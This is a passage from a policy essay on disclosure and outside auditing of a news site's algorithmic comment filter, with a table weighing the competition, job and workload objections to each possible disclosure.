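Without public disclosure, outsiders also can't raise questions that insiders don't think of. An auditor might test the comment filter in Spanish and English but never compare Mexican with Argentine slang. A reader in Buenos Aires whose jokes kept disappearing would think of that comparison if the site had published enough about the filter to link the deletions to slang.

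On its own, an auditor's conclusion that the filter "performs acceptably" doesn't help a reader contest a blocked comment or choose between two news sites. Other developers can't learn from the filter's mistakes either, so society loses some of the improvements that publication might have produced.

Finally, auditors need oversight too. Cofone and Strandburg accept that every intermediary brings a new principal-agent problem. An auditor who is paid by the site and hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's stated conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company, which removes one conflict of interest. A regulator could remove another by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee from the firm.

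Many of these losses can be avoided without revealing the design. The news site's contract could let the auditor publish the error rates, the testing method and any disagreement with the site, while keeping the words that trigger the filter secret. It could also make redactions expire after perhaps a year. By then a competitor would gain less from the details, and readers could still find out whether the auditor had been right.

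### The comment filter, audience by audience

The table shows how strong the objections about competition, jobs and extra work are for each disclosure the news site might make. A strong rating means the disclosure would have considerable drawbacks for the site, though other people's interests may still outweigh them. The ratings are judgements, and each assumes the site makes only that disclosure.

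They also depend on some assumptions. Commenters receive private replies but may repeat what they learn. Staff and the auditor must keep the design confidential. The site tells its staff before anyone else, so the jobs objection appears only in the staff column.

| What the site discloses | To commenters who ask | To staff | To an outside auditor | To the public, including competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
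| The fact of use | None of note | Jobs: moderate | None of note | None of note |
| The factors considered | Work: moderate | Jobs: weak | Work: weak | Work: weak. Competition: weak |
| Error rates in each language | Work: moderate | Jobs: strong if the filter is accurate, otherwise weak. Work: moderate | Work: moderate | Work: moderate |
| A summary of the training data | Work: moderate | Jobs: strong. Work: moderate | Work: moderate | Work: moderate. Competition: weak |
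| Design and thresholds | Work: moderate. Competition: weak | Jobs: moderate. Work: moderate | Work: moderate | Work: moderate. Competition: weak |
| Code or trained parameters | Work: strong. Competition: moderate | Jobs: weak. Work: moderate | Work: moderate | Work: strong. Competition: moderate |

The objection about competition is at most moderate for the news site, because it competes on its journalism. A vendor that sold the same filter to newspapers would have a strong objection to publishing the design or the code, and a moderate one to describing its data. Its objection to publishing error rates would be about the same as the site's. The site's best reason to withhold its exact thresholds from the public is that a spammer could adjust a message until it scored just below them.

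Extra work appears in most of the cells, but much of it is the same work. Once the site has spent 33 hours measuring its errors, giving the figures to all four audiences takes little more work than writing them up. Private replies are different because the work is ongoing. If 300 readers a month ask why a comment disappeared and each reply takes five minutes, the site spends 25 hours a month answering them. An automatic message naming the main factor would save most of that time. Publishing the code would be a larger job, because engineers would first have to remove passwords and readers' personal details.

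The jobs objection is strongest for the summary of the training data. Moderators would learn from it that the filter was trained on their past decisions, and that each correction they make now may improve it. Some might then correct it less carefully, like the workers who held back knowledge in the survey experiment by Cullen and colleagues. The site could offer them something in return, such as a promise to retrain anyone whose tasks disappear.

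The three ways of deciding lead to different disclosures from the table. A site that considered only its own interests would probably disclose only that it uses an algorithm and a few of the factors involved. Cofone and Strandburg's test would add the error rates in each language. A list modelled on the California report would also require some account of the training data, however good the error rates were. None of the three would routinely require the site to publish its code.

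If the Spanish error rate were 15% and the site couldn't explain it, the auditor should investigate. The auditor could examine the training data and the thresholds to find out whether the filter had been trained on too few Spanish comments or on the decisions of moderators who were too strict. Competitors would learn nothing about the design, and the main burden on the site would be the time it spent helping. The auditor should then publish the cause along with the error rate, because Spanish-speaking readers need both to judge whether the site has fixed the problem.
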